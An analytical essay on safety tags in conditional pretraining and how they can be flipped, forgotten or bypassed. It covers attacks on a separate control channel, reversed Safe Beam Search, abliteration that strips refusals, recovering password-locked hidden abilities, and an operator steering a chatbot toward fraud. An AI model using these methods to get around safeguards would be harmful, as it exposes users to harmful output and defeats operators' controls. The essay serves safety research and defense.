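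Gao and colleagues found evidence that models respond to such cues without any training on labels. Putting Wikipedia's domain before the prompt made the output less toxic even for their ordinary model, which they trained on documents without domains in front. The effect was larger in the model trained with domains.

Training on a tag may also make a model better at recognizing the tagged class from text alone. Sam and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish safe from unsafe web text. The probes separated the two more cleanly when the safety measures started earlier in pretraining, especially when those measures included the tag. This fits their finding that Safe Beam Search worked best when the measures were in place from the start. A model that recognizes unsafe text more readily might also be easier to get to produce it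 with a hostile prompt, but the probes don't test this because they detect information in the model whether or not the model acts on it.

### A separate channel for the control signal

Castillo and colleagues tried to keep the user's text from competing with the control signal by giving the signal its own input. In their main model, Mancelle-3B, an encoder processes the control signal and a decoder writes the text. The decoder uses the encoder's output through cross-attention, but the encoder receives nothing from the decoder, so the text can't change what the encoder has computed.

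Castillo and colleagues gave the encoder a vocabulary of 844 control units for topics, styles and other properties of text, instead of one pair of tags.

1. They split educational web pages into segments of 128 tokens and ran each segment through Gemma 3, a language model from Google.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, identified which of 65,536 features were active in each segment. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as a topic.
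3. They discarded unreliable features, grouped those with similar descriptions and selected 844 groups that together cover 7,208 features. Each group became a control unit with a description in words.
4. During pretraining, the encoder received from 1 to 48 units marked as present in the coming segment and up to 48 marked as absent.
5. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, they shuffled the continuations, so that a text often carried on with material from somewhere else. The preceding text then said little about what came next, and the model had to rely on the units.

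A short calculation explains why this should produce stronger control than a single tag. Let $C$ be the preceding text, $Y$ the next segment and $F$ the units that describe it. The lowest loss that a model can reach on a segment is the entropy $H(Y \mid C)$ if it ignores the units and $H(Y \mid C, F)$ if it uses them. Entropy measures how uncertain the segment still is. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

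$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F) = I(Y; F \mid C)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the units add beyond what the preceding text reveals, and it is the most a model can gain by using them. A good or bad tag can add at most one bit per sentence, and close to nothing when the context already makes the class obvious. The pressure to follow such a tag is therefore weakest after a hostile passage, where the tag matters most. Hundreds of units can add far more, and because the continuations are shuffled, the preceding text often doesn't reveal the same information.

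Mancelle-3B must also work when nobody sets the units, so it learns to predict the next segment's units from the text so far. In that mode the user's words influence the units through the prediction, so the separation is incomplete. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, but they expect that doing so would require access to the model's internals.

### How well the channel withstood attacks

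The tests use AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models toward concepts such as terms related to connections in electrical circuits. Castillo and colleagues turned each concept into a setting of the units, either by comparing example texts with and without the concept or by translating its one-sentence description. The model then answered unrelated instructions, and another language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for relevance to the instruction.

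Without an attack, Mancelle-3B reached a concept score of 1.31 with units set from examples. The similarly sized Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B scored 1.19 and 1.21 when the prompt asked for the concept. The differences are within the noise. Those two models wrote more fluently (1.57 and 1.45, compared with 0.97 for Mancelle-3B), after training on at least twenty times as much text.

The attacks added text to the instruction to make the concept disappear from a reply that stayed fluent.

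- **Suffix search:** a language model proposes up to eight additions per concept, and the search keeps those that lower the score.
- **Trained attacker:** a separate model learns over 40 rounds of reinforcement learning to write an addition of 64 tokens.
- **Soft prompt:** an optimizer with access to the model's internals adjusts four artificial tokens, which need not correspond to any text that a person could type.
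- **Blended tokens:** the same attack, but each artificial token has to be a mixture of real ones.

The table shows the share of the concept score that remained after each attack. For the trained attacker, it instead shows how many of the successfully steered concepts the attacker broke, meaning the score fell by at least half a point without a comparable loss of fluency. The last two rows are for Pythia-2.8B, an older model that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same steered conversations as their own model.

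| Steering method | Suffix search | Broken by trained attacker | Soft prompt | Blended tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, units from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% | 91% |
| Mancelle-3B, units from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prompt | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% | 51% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% | 50% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow a steering prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% | 33% |
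| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow a list of attributes | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% | 42% |

The separate channel resisted attacks much better than an ordinary prompt. Part of the advantage over Qwen and SmolLM3 comes from the steered conversations used in fine-tuning, since Pythia also became fairly resistant to the suffix search after training on them. After that attack, Pythia still scored higher than Mancelle-3B (1.41 compared with 1.23) because it had started higher. The difference was clear under stronger attacks such as the soft prompt, which reduced the fine-tuned Pythia's score from 1.66 to 0.56 but Mancelle-3B's only from 1.30 to 1.06.

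Castillo and colleagues also trained a 400-million-weight version and a conventional model of nearly the same size on the same data. Across the four attacks, the version with the channel finished with scores of 1.25 to 1.50, while no steering method on the conventional model finished above 0.83. As a share of the starting score, however, the conventional model looked about as robust, though none of its usable steering methods had started above about 0.9, so the attacks had little to remove. The comparison is good evidence that the channel steers strongly, but weaker evidence of its robustness.

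Three people rated 150 replies to check the judge's scores. Their ratings for the presence of the concept matched the judge's in 60% of cases, and pairs of raters agreed with each other in 54%. That is enough agreement to trust the large gaps in the table, but not differences of a few points.

### Where the protection gives way

All of the attacks on Mancelle-3B used full steering strength, where the chosen units completely replace the ones the model would predict. At half strength, the concept score was only 0.37, barely above the 0.27 without steering. An operator who wants to prevent one kind of output while leaving the model otherwise free might prefer a weaker setting, but the attacks didn't test how robust that would be.

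An attacker with access to the model's internals can mount a stronger attack. Each token in Mancelle-3B selects an input vector and 14 further vectors, which the model adds in every other layer. In the soft-prompt test, Castillo and colleagues calculated the 14 vectors from the input vector to keep the attack comparable with those on other models. When they optimized all 15 vectors freely, only 28% of the concept score remained. The optimized vectors lay far outside the range of real tokens, so typed text couldn't reproduce them. In a smaller test, replacing each blended token with the nearest real one removed nearly all of the attack's effect.

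In another test, they subtracted a concept from the model's activity while it was writing. This removed up to 39% of the concept score when the units came from examples, with fluency still at 80% or more of its original level. The same attack removed at most 17% from prompt steering on Qwen and SmolLM3. The separate channel protects against hostile text but gives no special protection against someone who can edit the model's activity, as anyone with the weights can.

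The method also makes models less capable. On a combined score for six tests, where guessing scores 0, Mancelle-3B reached 0.317 and the fine-tuned Pythia without steered conversations reached 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to repeating their training data nearly ten times. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller version scored 0.154 while the conventional model trained on the same data scored 0.221. Castillo and colleagues also estimate that labeling a dataset large enough to use without repetition would take about half as much computing power as the pretraining itself.

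### Would a malicious setting be harder to counteract?

Castillo and colleagues report no test with a harmful setting, so any answer is an inference from their results with other concepts. Those results suggest that reserved tokens can stop users from switching the tag, at least when users try to correct the model in text. Their suffix search started from the sentence "Please avoid the target concept while remaining helpful and responsive." If the concept were fraud, a well-meaning user would write roughly this to correct the model. The search for better wordings removed most of the concept when the model was steered by prompt, but 8% to 12% when it was steered through the separate channel.

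Suppose an intruder or a dishonest employee sets a chatbot's units so that it promotes a fraudulent investment. Users can't see the units. Asking for honest advice would probably do little, and so would an operator's instruction at the start of every conversation, since both reach the model as text. Either might well work against a malicious prompt in an ordinary model. The design makes the model more obedient to whoever controls the channel, which is an advantage only if that person is trustworthy.

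This inference is uncertain. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might weaken a harmful setting, but the fine-tuning data that Castillo and colleagues list includes no set devoted to refusals. The units also come from educational web pages and may represent some kinds of harm poorly. An operator who notices the problem can reset the units or block harmful replies with a separate filter, and neither remedy depends on how the model responds to text.

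A flip in this design could be as simple as reversing a sign. Castillo and colleagues found that the most effective way to steer a model away from a concept was to invert the setting that steers towards it. If an operator used such an inverted setting to keep a model away from scams, anyone with access to the channel could invert it again and steer the model towards them. Castillo and colleagues also produced this effect by accident. When they described in words what the model should avoid, the translation into units picked up the unwanted concept and made it more prominent.

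With the tag designs, a flip can only call up a class that the developer labeled. The channel also removes that limit. Someone can combine its 844 units into an undesirable class that nobody defined in advance, and with the translation tool they can do it by writing a sentence. An operator might want to offer that tool to users as a convenient way to set the tone of replies. Users could then set the units by typing, and the one-way connection between encoder and decoder would no longer keep them from choosing a harmful setting.

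## What happens when the tag is missing, wrong or forgotten?

A conditionally pretrained model can also leave its good mode when nobody is attacking it. The operator's software may omit the good tag, a bug may swap the two tags, or later training may weaken what the model learned about them.

### Running without a tag

In the sentence-level design, if the software leaves out the good tag and doesn't block either tag, the model will probably generate one itself, because nearly every training sentence began with a tag. A calibrated model picks each tag about as often as it occurred in training, then writes a sentence of that kind, so its output has the same mix of the two kinds as an ordinary model's. If the software leaves out the good tag but blocks both tags, the model has to start with plain text. The only untagged sentences it saw in training were the 1% that Korbak and colleagues picked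 at random, so those sentences contain the same mix.

Forgetting the good tag would then return the average toxicity score to roughly the ordinary model's 0.0141. The estimate for the bad tag was 0.0148, so in that experiment, forgetting the tag would be almost as bad as flipping it. If only the worst 5% of sentences had a bad tag, forgetting the good tag would still give about 0.0141, but flipping it would give about 0.26.

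An occasional failure matters too. If the software drops the tag from one request in ten, the average rises from 0.0011 to about 0.0024.

Gao and colleagues left out the web domains in the last tenth of training, so an operator who supplies no domain still runs their model in a mode it was trained for. Prabhumoye and colleagues also ran their tests of accuracy and bias detection without labels.

### Tags that the model generates itself

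Supplying the good tag at the start doesn't guarantee that the whole text will be good, because the model can generate a bad tag before a later sentence. If the chance of a bad tag is 5% at each sentence, the chance of at least one over twenty sentences is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A bad sentence also makes another bad tag more likely, so the model may keep writing bad sentences after the first.

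Korbak and colleagues blocked both tags in the toxicity and personal-data experiments for this reason. For code, they blocked only the bad tag, let the model put a good tag before each new line and deleted those tags afterwards. In the other experiments, only the first sentence had a good tag. Later sentences depended on the context to stay clean, and in training a bad sentence could well follow a good one. This may be another reason why text generated under the good tag was more toxic than the training sentences with that tag.

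The tag's position could also have weakened the defense against hostile prompts. Korbak and colleagues put the good tag before the prompt, so it preceded text that their software would usually have tagged as bad. That combination was very rare in the training data. A second good tag between the prompt and the response might have worked better, but they don't report trying one.

Sam and colleagues ended generation when their model produced the warning token under Safe Beam Search, and they suggested that an operator could then show a ready-made refusal. Stopping there can also cut off harmless replies. On ordinary requests, the models trained with the tag from early on refused somewhat more often under Safe Beam Search, although more of the replies they did complete were helpful.

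### Using the blocked tag as a warning

Before the software blocks a tag, it can record the tag's probability. Dearnaley proposed using this number as a warning light that shows, token by token, how close the model is to switching into unwanted behavior, including when a hostile prompt is the cause. In the sentence-level design, the warning before sentence $i$ is

$$a_i = \pi_\theta(c^i = \text{bad} \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i})$$

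Before the model writes a sentence, it estimates how likely that sentence is to belong to the undesirable class. The software could use this estimate to stop, go back or alert a person in time.

The warning is useful only if the bad tag is fairly rare. A reading of 50% stands out when the tag is on 1% of the data, but if the tag is on 95%, the warning is on nearly all the time. Even with a rare tag, false alarms could be common. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 is about to turn harmful, and the alarm catches 90% of these but also goes off before 1% of harmless sentences. Only about one alarm in twelve would then be correct. That might be good enough to trigger a second check, but not to block a user automatically.

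Safe Beam Search is the closest thing to a test of this idea, and its success suggests that the warning token's probability carries information about risk. But ranking drafts is easier than raising an alarm, because the riskier of two drafts only has to score higher than the other.

### Harmful text and text about harm

Conditional pretraining depends on accurate labels. A commenter on Dearnaley's post objected that a model unable to produce bad text would also be unable to explain why something is bad or warn anyone about it. Dearnaley replied that this depends on the tagging. A sentence that accurately reports someone's accusation of lying isn't deceitful, so it shouldn't get a deceit tag. The labeling software has to distinguish doing something harmful from discussing it.

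A classifier that scores one sentence at a time can't take the surrounding sentences into account. Korbak and colleagues split documents into sentences because Detoxify was trained mainly on short comments. If a newspaper quotes an insult and condemns it in the next sentence, the classifier scores the quotation without the condemnation.

Better labels make the good mode more useful but also make a flip more dangerous. Suppose scam emails make up 0.2% of the training text and warnings about scams make up 0.8%. If a crude classifier tags both as bad, the good mode learns to avoid the whole subject, and four fifths of the output under the bad tag consists of warnings. If a careful classifier tags only the scams, the good mode can warn people about them. But everything under the bad tag is then a scam, and the lift for a scam rises from at most 100 to at most 500.

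Maini and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by rewriting training text. They asked for text that explains why a subject is sensitive and keeps each sentence safe when read alone, so the model also trains on untagged text about harmful subjects. They tested 300 harmless requests about controversial or harmful-sounding subjects. Safety pretraining didn't appear to make the model less helpful on these, although they mention a modest increase in unnecessary refusals in their introduction.

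### A precedent for accidental inversion

Could a simple programming error turn a safety method into its opposite? It has happened with a related method. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues described the case in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training GPT-2 to continue texts in a positive tone. People picked the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their preferences as a rating $r$, and training pushed GPT-2 towards text $y$ with a high total reward:

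$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term, the KL penalty, which keeps the output close to natural language.

While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced an error that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the penalty. The natural reading is that the two reversals canceled out for the penalty and left only the rating upside down:

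$$R_{\text{error}}(y) = -r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The model stayed fluent and moved towards the worst-rated text. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to halt training, as Toyota workers can halt the production line. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account and reports that the model had 774 million weights.

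The case is good evidence that a small error can invert a safety method without making the output look broken, but weaker evidence about how bad a flipped tag would be. Under the reversed reward, the best possible model generates a text $y$ with probability proportional to $\rho(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a value the researchers used for one of their summarization tasks, a one-point lower rating makes a text about 22,000 times more likely relative to the original model. The reversed reward therefore raises the probability of the worst text most, whereas a tag raises the probability of everything in its class by the same factor.

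Similar errors could happen with tags. For example, Korbak and colleagues list a positive toxicity threshold, but their reward is never positive. A programmer who copied both literally would give every sentence the bad tag, and the model would never learn what the good tag means. A programmer who corrected the sign in the wrong place could swap the tags, and might find out only after paying for the whole pretraining run.

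An error in the decoding software is easier to fix but takes effect at once. Dearnaley suggested that operators could raise or lower a tag's probability instead of blocking it completely. Software commonly does this by adding a number $b$ to the token's score, which multiplies its odds by $e^b$. Subtracting 5 reduces a 1% chance of the bad tag to about 0.007%, but if a programmer adds 5 by mistake, the chance rises to about 60%.

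Developers can catch a complete swap by generating text under each tag and scoring it before release. If the toxicity scores above are treated as probabilities, 1,000 samples would contain about one toxic text under a correct good tag and about fifteen under a swapped one.

### Whether later training wears the tag out

Developers usually teach a pretrained model to follow instructions before releasing it, and customers may train it further. Even harmless training of this kind can weaken safety behavior.

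Maini and colleagues tested this by training their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after instruction tuning. Before this training, all of the models fulfilled almost none of the harmful requests, so the tag's benefit was hard to see. Afterwards, the models differed widely in how many they fulfilled.

| Training before the mathematics | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
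| Ordinary pretraining, no tag | 38.8% |
| Ordinary pretraining, tag added in instruction tuning | about 30% |
| Pretraining with rewritten, refusal and moral texts, no tag | 20.0% |
| The same texts, with the tag from the start of pretraining | about 8% |

The comparison between 8% and 30% probably overstates the early tag's benefit. The model with the early tag was also trained on the other safety texts, while Maini and colleagues describe the pretraining of the model it is compared with simply as standard. It is fairer to compare each tagged model with the most similar untagged one. Adding the tag early still works much better by that measure, cutting attack success by about 60%, compared with about 23% for adding it late.

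During instruction tuning, Maini and colleagues also refreshed the early tag by adding what they call a small fraction (10%) of tagged completions from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, so that the model would keep interpreting the tag correctly. The 10% could refer to that dataset or to the whole tuning mixture. Either way, the result shows that a tag learned in pretraining and refreshed afterwards survives some mathematics training, but not that it would have survived without the added completions.

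Korbak and colleagues found that tags added partway through pretraining are weaker even before any further training. They added the two tags to partly trained ordinary models, giving each new token the average of the existing tokens' input vectors plus a little noise. The models got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens before improving. On personal data, where lower scores are better, the final score was 0.0018 with tags for the last half of training and 0.0013 with tags throughout. Under hostile prompts, it took ten rounds of attack to push the model with tags throughout to the score that a model with late tags reached after one.

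### How early to introduce the tag

Sam and colleagues studied the timing more closely. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text and adding the safety measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout. They repeated the experiment without the tag, using only rewritten text and refusals. The table shows which starting points worked best when the measures included the tag.

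| Test | Ordinary sampling | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | 20% | 0% |
| Against attack text optimized by a program | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Introducing the tag at the start of training works best if the operator uses Safe Beam Search and the concern is ordinary later training. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the tag's probability, and in that case training on safe text for a period before introducing the tag seems to help. However, a later start made Safe Beam Search harder to defeat with optimized attacks, as the last row shows.

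Starting the measures early didn't appear to reduce ability. Average accuracy on seven tests was 37.2% when they began at once, 36.7% when they began at 20%, 35.6% when they began at 60%, and 36.1% with safe text only. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, was 12.7% with an immediate start and 5.8% with a start at 60%.

An earlier start also meant more tagged text, more refusals and more rewritten pages, so the models differed in more than timing. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more of this material didn't consistently make a model safer. That argument is convincing for ordinary sampling, where the middle starting points often did best, but weaker for Safe Beam Search, where the model with the most tagged text usually did best.

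The mathematics training was also mild, with a single pass through harmless problems. Training meant to remove the protection would be a harder test. Neither study generated text with the warning token in the input after the mathematics training, so it is unknown whether that form of tag flipping still works. A reversed search probably would still work, because it relies on the same probabilities that kept Safe Beam Search effective.

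## What changes when outsiders hold the weights?

A provider that runs a conditionally pretrained model on its own servers can protect the tag in several ways, but these protections are all in the software around the model. People who download the weights run them with their own software and can leave all of them out, and many would do so without meaning any harm.

### Four safeguards outside the weights

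The provider filters typed text so that users can't insert reserved tokens. Someone with the weights can skip this filter and give the model token IDs directly.

The provider's software also adds the good tag to each request. A new user who doesn't know about the tag will leave it out, and the estimates for the toxicity experiment suggest that the output is then about as toxic as an ordinary model's. A user who knows about the tags can insert the bad one as easily as the good one.

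General-purpose decoding software isn't designed to block the bad tag, so a model with sentence-level tags can switch to that tag midway through a text.

Safe Beam Search is perhaps the safeguard that honest users are most likely to drop, because it needs so much computation. Ordinary beam search with $k$ drafts runs the model about $k$ times per token. Safe Beam Search looks one token ahead for each draft's $N$ candidate tokens, which takes about $kN$ runs. With four drafts and eight candidates each, that is 32 runs per token, compared with four for ordinary beam search and one for simple sampling.

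Anyone who has the weights can flip the tag without further training the model. The weights stay exactly as the developer published them, so comparing them with the original wouldn't reveal the flip.

### Refusals in an ordinary open model

Developers of ordinary open models usually train them to refuse harmful requests. This protection is in the weights, so it works with any software. To get past it, someone has to find a prompt that defeats it, train the model further, or interfere with the model's internal activity while it runs. Abliteration takes the last approach by estimating which pattern of activity accompanies a refusal and suppressing it.

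*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) tested ten models before and after abliteration, an edit meant to remove a model's refusals, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts for each model. Among the widely used open models, GLM-4 and Llama 3.3 refused fewer harmful requests after the edit, but Qwen3 refused no fewer. Removing refusals therefore takes little more effort than flipping a tag for some open models, while others need a stronger method.

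Six of the ten models were variants from *Safety Pretraining*. The variant with rewritten text but no tag or refusal training lost many of its refusals. Adding the tag kept the loss small, and the full recipe lost the fewest refusals. With only 50 harmful prompts per model, a difference of a few refusals could be due to chance. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that refusal training alone is the most fragile approach, but none of the six variants they list used only refusal training.

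These results favor tagging, since it seems to make refusals harder to remove. But the test didn't include tag flipping. A model that still refuses after abliteration might produce harmful text once someone puts the warning token in its input.

### How much work a published tag saves

Dearnaley objected to publishing a model with a criminality tag because anyone, including criminals, could turn the tag on. He thought some behaviors should almost never be available and whether others should be available depends on the context, so a model that makes all of them easy to switch on is harder to keep safe.

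An ordinary model trained on the same text without labels has learned the same material, so publishing that model also releases the material. But the tag in a conditionally pretrained model may make the material easier to extract.

Sampling gives a rough measure of the difference. Suppose somebody generates texts until one of a harmful kind $H$ appears. This takes $1/p(H)$ attempts on average with an ordinary model and $1/p(H \mid \text{bad})$ with the bad tag. Dividing the first number by the second gives the lift again:

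$$\frac{1/p(H)}{1/p(H \mid \text{bad})} = \frac{p(H \mid \text{bad})}{p(H)} \le \frac{1}{p(\text{bad})}$$

If the bad tag covers 1% of the training text, using it cuts the number of attempts needed to get harmful text by a factor of at most 100. The tag helps less when the prompt already suggests harmful text.

The value of the saving depends on what the person wants. It matters little for a single abusive message, since a hundred attempts with a small model take very little computing power and a free toxicity classifier can pick out the result. Someone sending a million scam emails would benefit much more from needing only a hundredth of the computing power. The tag helps less with technical instructions, because someone who can't tell a working procedure from a faulty one has the same problem with or without it.

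Someone with the weights of an ordinary model could also train a bad tag into it. Lu and colleagues similarly trained finished models to respond to tokens for five levels of toxicity. This requires labeled text and a training run, whereas anyone who downloads a conditionally pretrained model already benefits from the developer's labeling. Few criminals could afford to label a pretraining set as carefully as Dearnaley proposed. He wanted labels precise enough to separate deceit from an accurate report of deceit, and he suggested building the classifiers with a model like GPT-4.

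I find the reply convincing for broad, crude tags on text that anybody can recognize. It's much less convincing for a narrow tag that took expensive labeling, because the developer has already done work that someone misusing the model would otherwise have to do.

Dearnaley also hoped that flexible tags would make open models without safeguards less attractive, since one model could allow adult material in some settings and block it in others. But a provider can offer this flexibility from its own servers, so this is a weak argument for publishing the tagged weights.

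### Password-locked models

The nearest experiment suggests that publishing the weights but keeping the tag secret would offer little protection. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

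Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered a locked ability completely. Training on one ability could also unlock others, even some with different passwords. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked, though less reliably.

Someone with the weights may therefore not need to know the secret. A single-token tag would also be hard to hide, because a vocabulary of 50,000 entries is small enough to search. Secret random strings would be much harder to guess, but they would not protect against further training.

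The comparison with conditional pretraining isn't exact. Greenblatt and colleagues added their password locks after pretraining, and a separation that a model learns from the start might be harder to undo. In *Safety Pretraining*, a tag introduced early survived mathematics training better than one introduced late. But the password locks hid competence, while a bad tag mostly affects how often the model produces harmful text, and a few examples may be enough to change that frequency.

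### The SafeLM models

Maini and colleagues published the weights of SafeLM, the model family from *Safety Pretraining*, and their project page describes the code, data and weights as open-source. What a tag flip could elicit from these models depends on which harmful text their training data kept in its original wording.

Maini and colleagues treated web text according to its safety score:

| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
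|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept unchanged, without the tag |
| 1 to 3 | From mild swearing to stereotypes and moderate violence | Rewritten as educational text |
| 4 and 5 | Slurs, extremist views, threats, instructions for illegal acts | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

The rewriting keeps as much factual content as possible. In one example from Maini and colleagues, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child. Facts from such pages are available to the model in its normal mode, so nobody needs to flip the tag to reach them.

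Maini and colleagues inserted warning tags between the original words, so any web text they tagged stayed in the training data in raw form. They don't specify which scores triggered the tag for their final tagged model.

The team publishes its models on Hugging Face under the name locuslab, and judging by their file names, several of those listed in locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining* appear to use the tag. One name contains `score0`, `rephrase123`, `ref45` and `metadata45_10p`, which seems to mean the model was trained on unchanged text with a score of 0, rewritten text from scores 1 to 3, refusals based on scores 4 and 5, and the original text of scores 4 and 5 with warnings at a rate of 10%. A similar name contains `metadata_5p`, which fits the usual 5% rate but doesn't identify the scores. A third contains `all_raw_folders_meta`, which suggests that all of the raw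 text stayed in, with the tag on the unsafe part. Another seems to match the 60% starting point that Sam and colleagues tested. These readings are guesses, and the training settings could prove them wrong.

The main SafeLM models may not have a tag. The page for the base model, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, describes scoring, rewriting and refusal training but no tag. Its sample code loads a file whose name refers to rewriting, refusals and moral education but not to metadata. The page for the chat version, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, has the same description and a similar file name. If these names are accurate, neither model has a trained tag to flip. The list of files shows 302 downloads for the chat version and 6 to 11 for each variant that appears to have the tag.

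This also affects how safe the main models are. The 8.4% attack success rate in Maini and colleagues' abstract would describe a different model from the one most people download. The main chat model would correspond to the 20.0% they measured after mathematics training without the tag. That weaker protection is at least in the weights, so users keep it whatever software they run. Rewritten text reduced attack success from 38.8% to 33.6%, refusals reduced it to 25.1%, and moral lessons to 20.0%. The further drop to about 8% may depend on Safe Beam Search, because Maini and colleagues don't make clear whether they used it for that figure.

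### What a flip of SafeLM could reach

For the tagged variants, the classifier results allow an estimate of what the tagged text contains. Maini and colleagues compared their classifiers' scores with scores from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini on about 3,000 held-out texts. GPT-4o-mini gave 2.4% of the texts a score of 4 or 5. The combined classifier, which is used to label training data as unsafe, flagged far more of them.

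The table shows two cases calculated from those counts. In the first, the tag covers everything the classifier scored 1 or higher. In the second, it covers only what the classifier scored 4 or 5.

| Scores with the tag | Share of all texts | Highest possible lift | Tagged texts with a reference score of 4 or 5 | Tagged texts with a reference score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 37% | 2.7 | 6% | 61% |
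| 4 and 5 | 9% | 11 | 25% | 26% |

After a flip, a calibrated model with the broad tag would write mostly harmless text, and about one text in sixteen would be clearly unsafe. With the narrow tag, about one in four would be clearly unsafe. The unsafe texts would include slurs, conspiracy theories, bad medical advice and other material, and only some would contain dangerous instructions.

The real proportions could differ because the held-out texts appear to come from general web pages, whereas SafeLM's training data was largely educational pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. The unsafe part of that training data is probably smaller and milder. A smaller tagged share would raise the highest possible lift, but it wouldn't make the tagged text more harmful.

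SafeLM is also too weak to be a good source of working instructions, and flipping its tags could make it more offensive but would hardly make it more capable. The version trained with rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons scored 28.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%, and solved 4.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

The model's weakness makes it suitable for measuring a flip. Researchers could take the variant that seems to have been trained on all the raw text and run it three ways: with the warning token in its input, without the token, and with Safe Beam Search reversed. They could then score the outputs with a classifier. Dearnaley pointed out that reproducing bad behavior on demand can help researchers test other safeguards if they keep the model contained. The risk of doing so is low with a model this small.

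### Leaked and stolen weights

A developer who never publishes a model can still lose control of it through a leak or theft. The person with the copy then has the same control as someone who downloaded an open model, and all four of the provider's safeguards are gone.

Theft is worse than publication in one respect. Before publishing a model, a developer can test what a flip produces and try to remove the undesirable class. A thief takes the version that the provider uses internally, with that class still in it. The thief might not get the tokenizer or the documentation that identifies the tag, but the search and further training described above would make up for much of that.

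The risk of theft also lasts as long as any copy of the weights exists, including backups of models that the provider no longer offers. If the risk were 3% a year, it would add up to about 14% over five years.

The damage the tag adds depends on who gets the weights. A group skilled enough to break into a well-guarded server can probably also train a model on a few demonstrations, so the tag would save it little work. If the weights then spread publicly, they reach people who can run a model but not train one. Without an easy switch like the tag, these people might not get harmful output at all.

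## Is harmful output easier to reach than in a filtered model?

Instead of tagging the undesirable class, a developer can remove it from the training data and train a filtered model. The tag only saves an attacker some work compared with using an ordinary model, but a filtered model may lack the harmful material altogether. When harmful output depends on specialized knowledge, the evidence suggests that flipping a tag is easier than retraining a filtered model to produce it. Filtering seems to protect much less against insults or a general willingness to comply with harmful requests.

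### The argument in three premises

The case for filtering over conditional pretraining rests on three claims:

1. Conditional pretraining trains the model on the undesirable class.
2. The bad tag retrieves what the model learned from that class at almost no cost.
3. A filtered model never learned this material, so somebody has to teach it first.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they briefly argue that conditional training still teaches a model harmful knowledge, which jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) might then elicit. They didn't train a tagged model to test this.

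The claim about training is true by construction, but there is much less evidence for the claim about retrieval. Lu and colleagues found that undesirable labels produced worse text, but in a model that had already finished pretraining. None of the studies cited here used a bad tag to retrieve dangerous knowledge.

For an ideal model, a short calculation gives the size of the difference. Suppose that harmful passages make up a share $h$ of the data, and that a classifier flags a share $f$ of all text and catches a fraction $r$ of the harmful passages. A developer can tag the flagged text or delete it. The share of harmful output is then

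$$P(H \mid \text{bad tag}) = \frac{r\,h}{f} \qquad\qquad P(H \mid \text{filtered}) = \frac{(1-r)\,h}{1-f}$$

The expression for the filtered model also applies to the conditionally pretrained model under its good tag, because both reproduce the text that the classifier passed. In theory, the two methods are therefore equally safe in normal use, and differ only in that conditional pretraining adds a bad mode.

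In the earlier example, the bad tag covered 1.2% of the data and 90% of the harmful passages. Three quarters of the output under that tag is harmful, compared with about 0.1% of the filtered model's output. Someone sampling at random would need one or two attempts to get harmful text with the tag and about a thousand from the filtered model. A hostile prompt or some further training would narrow that gap. The calculation doesn't account for whether the harmful text is correct.

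The claim that somebody must teach a filtered model first is the easiest to test, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly.

### Filtering biology out of a 6.9-billion-weight model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. They used a two-stage filter to remove this text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens, the annealing phase, came from a mixture with more scientific papers.

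1. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had marked as relevant to biological threats. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained on a blocklist.
2. Software searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stayed in the data, which was the case for more than 90%.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated whether they contained the unwanted knowledge. Documents above a low threshold left the training set.

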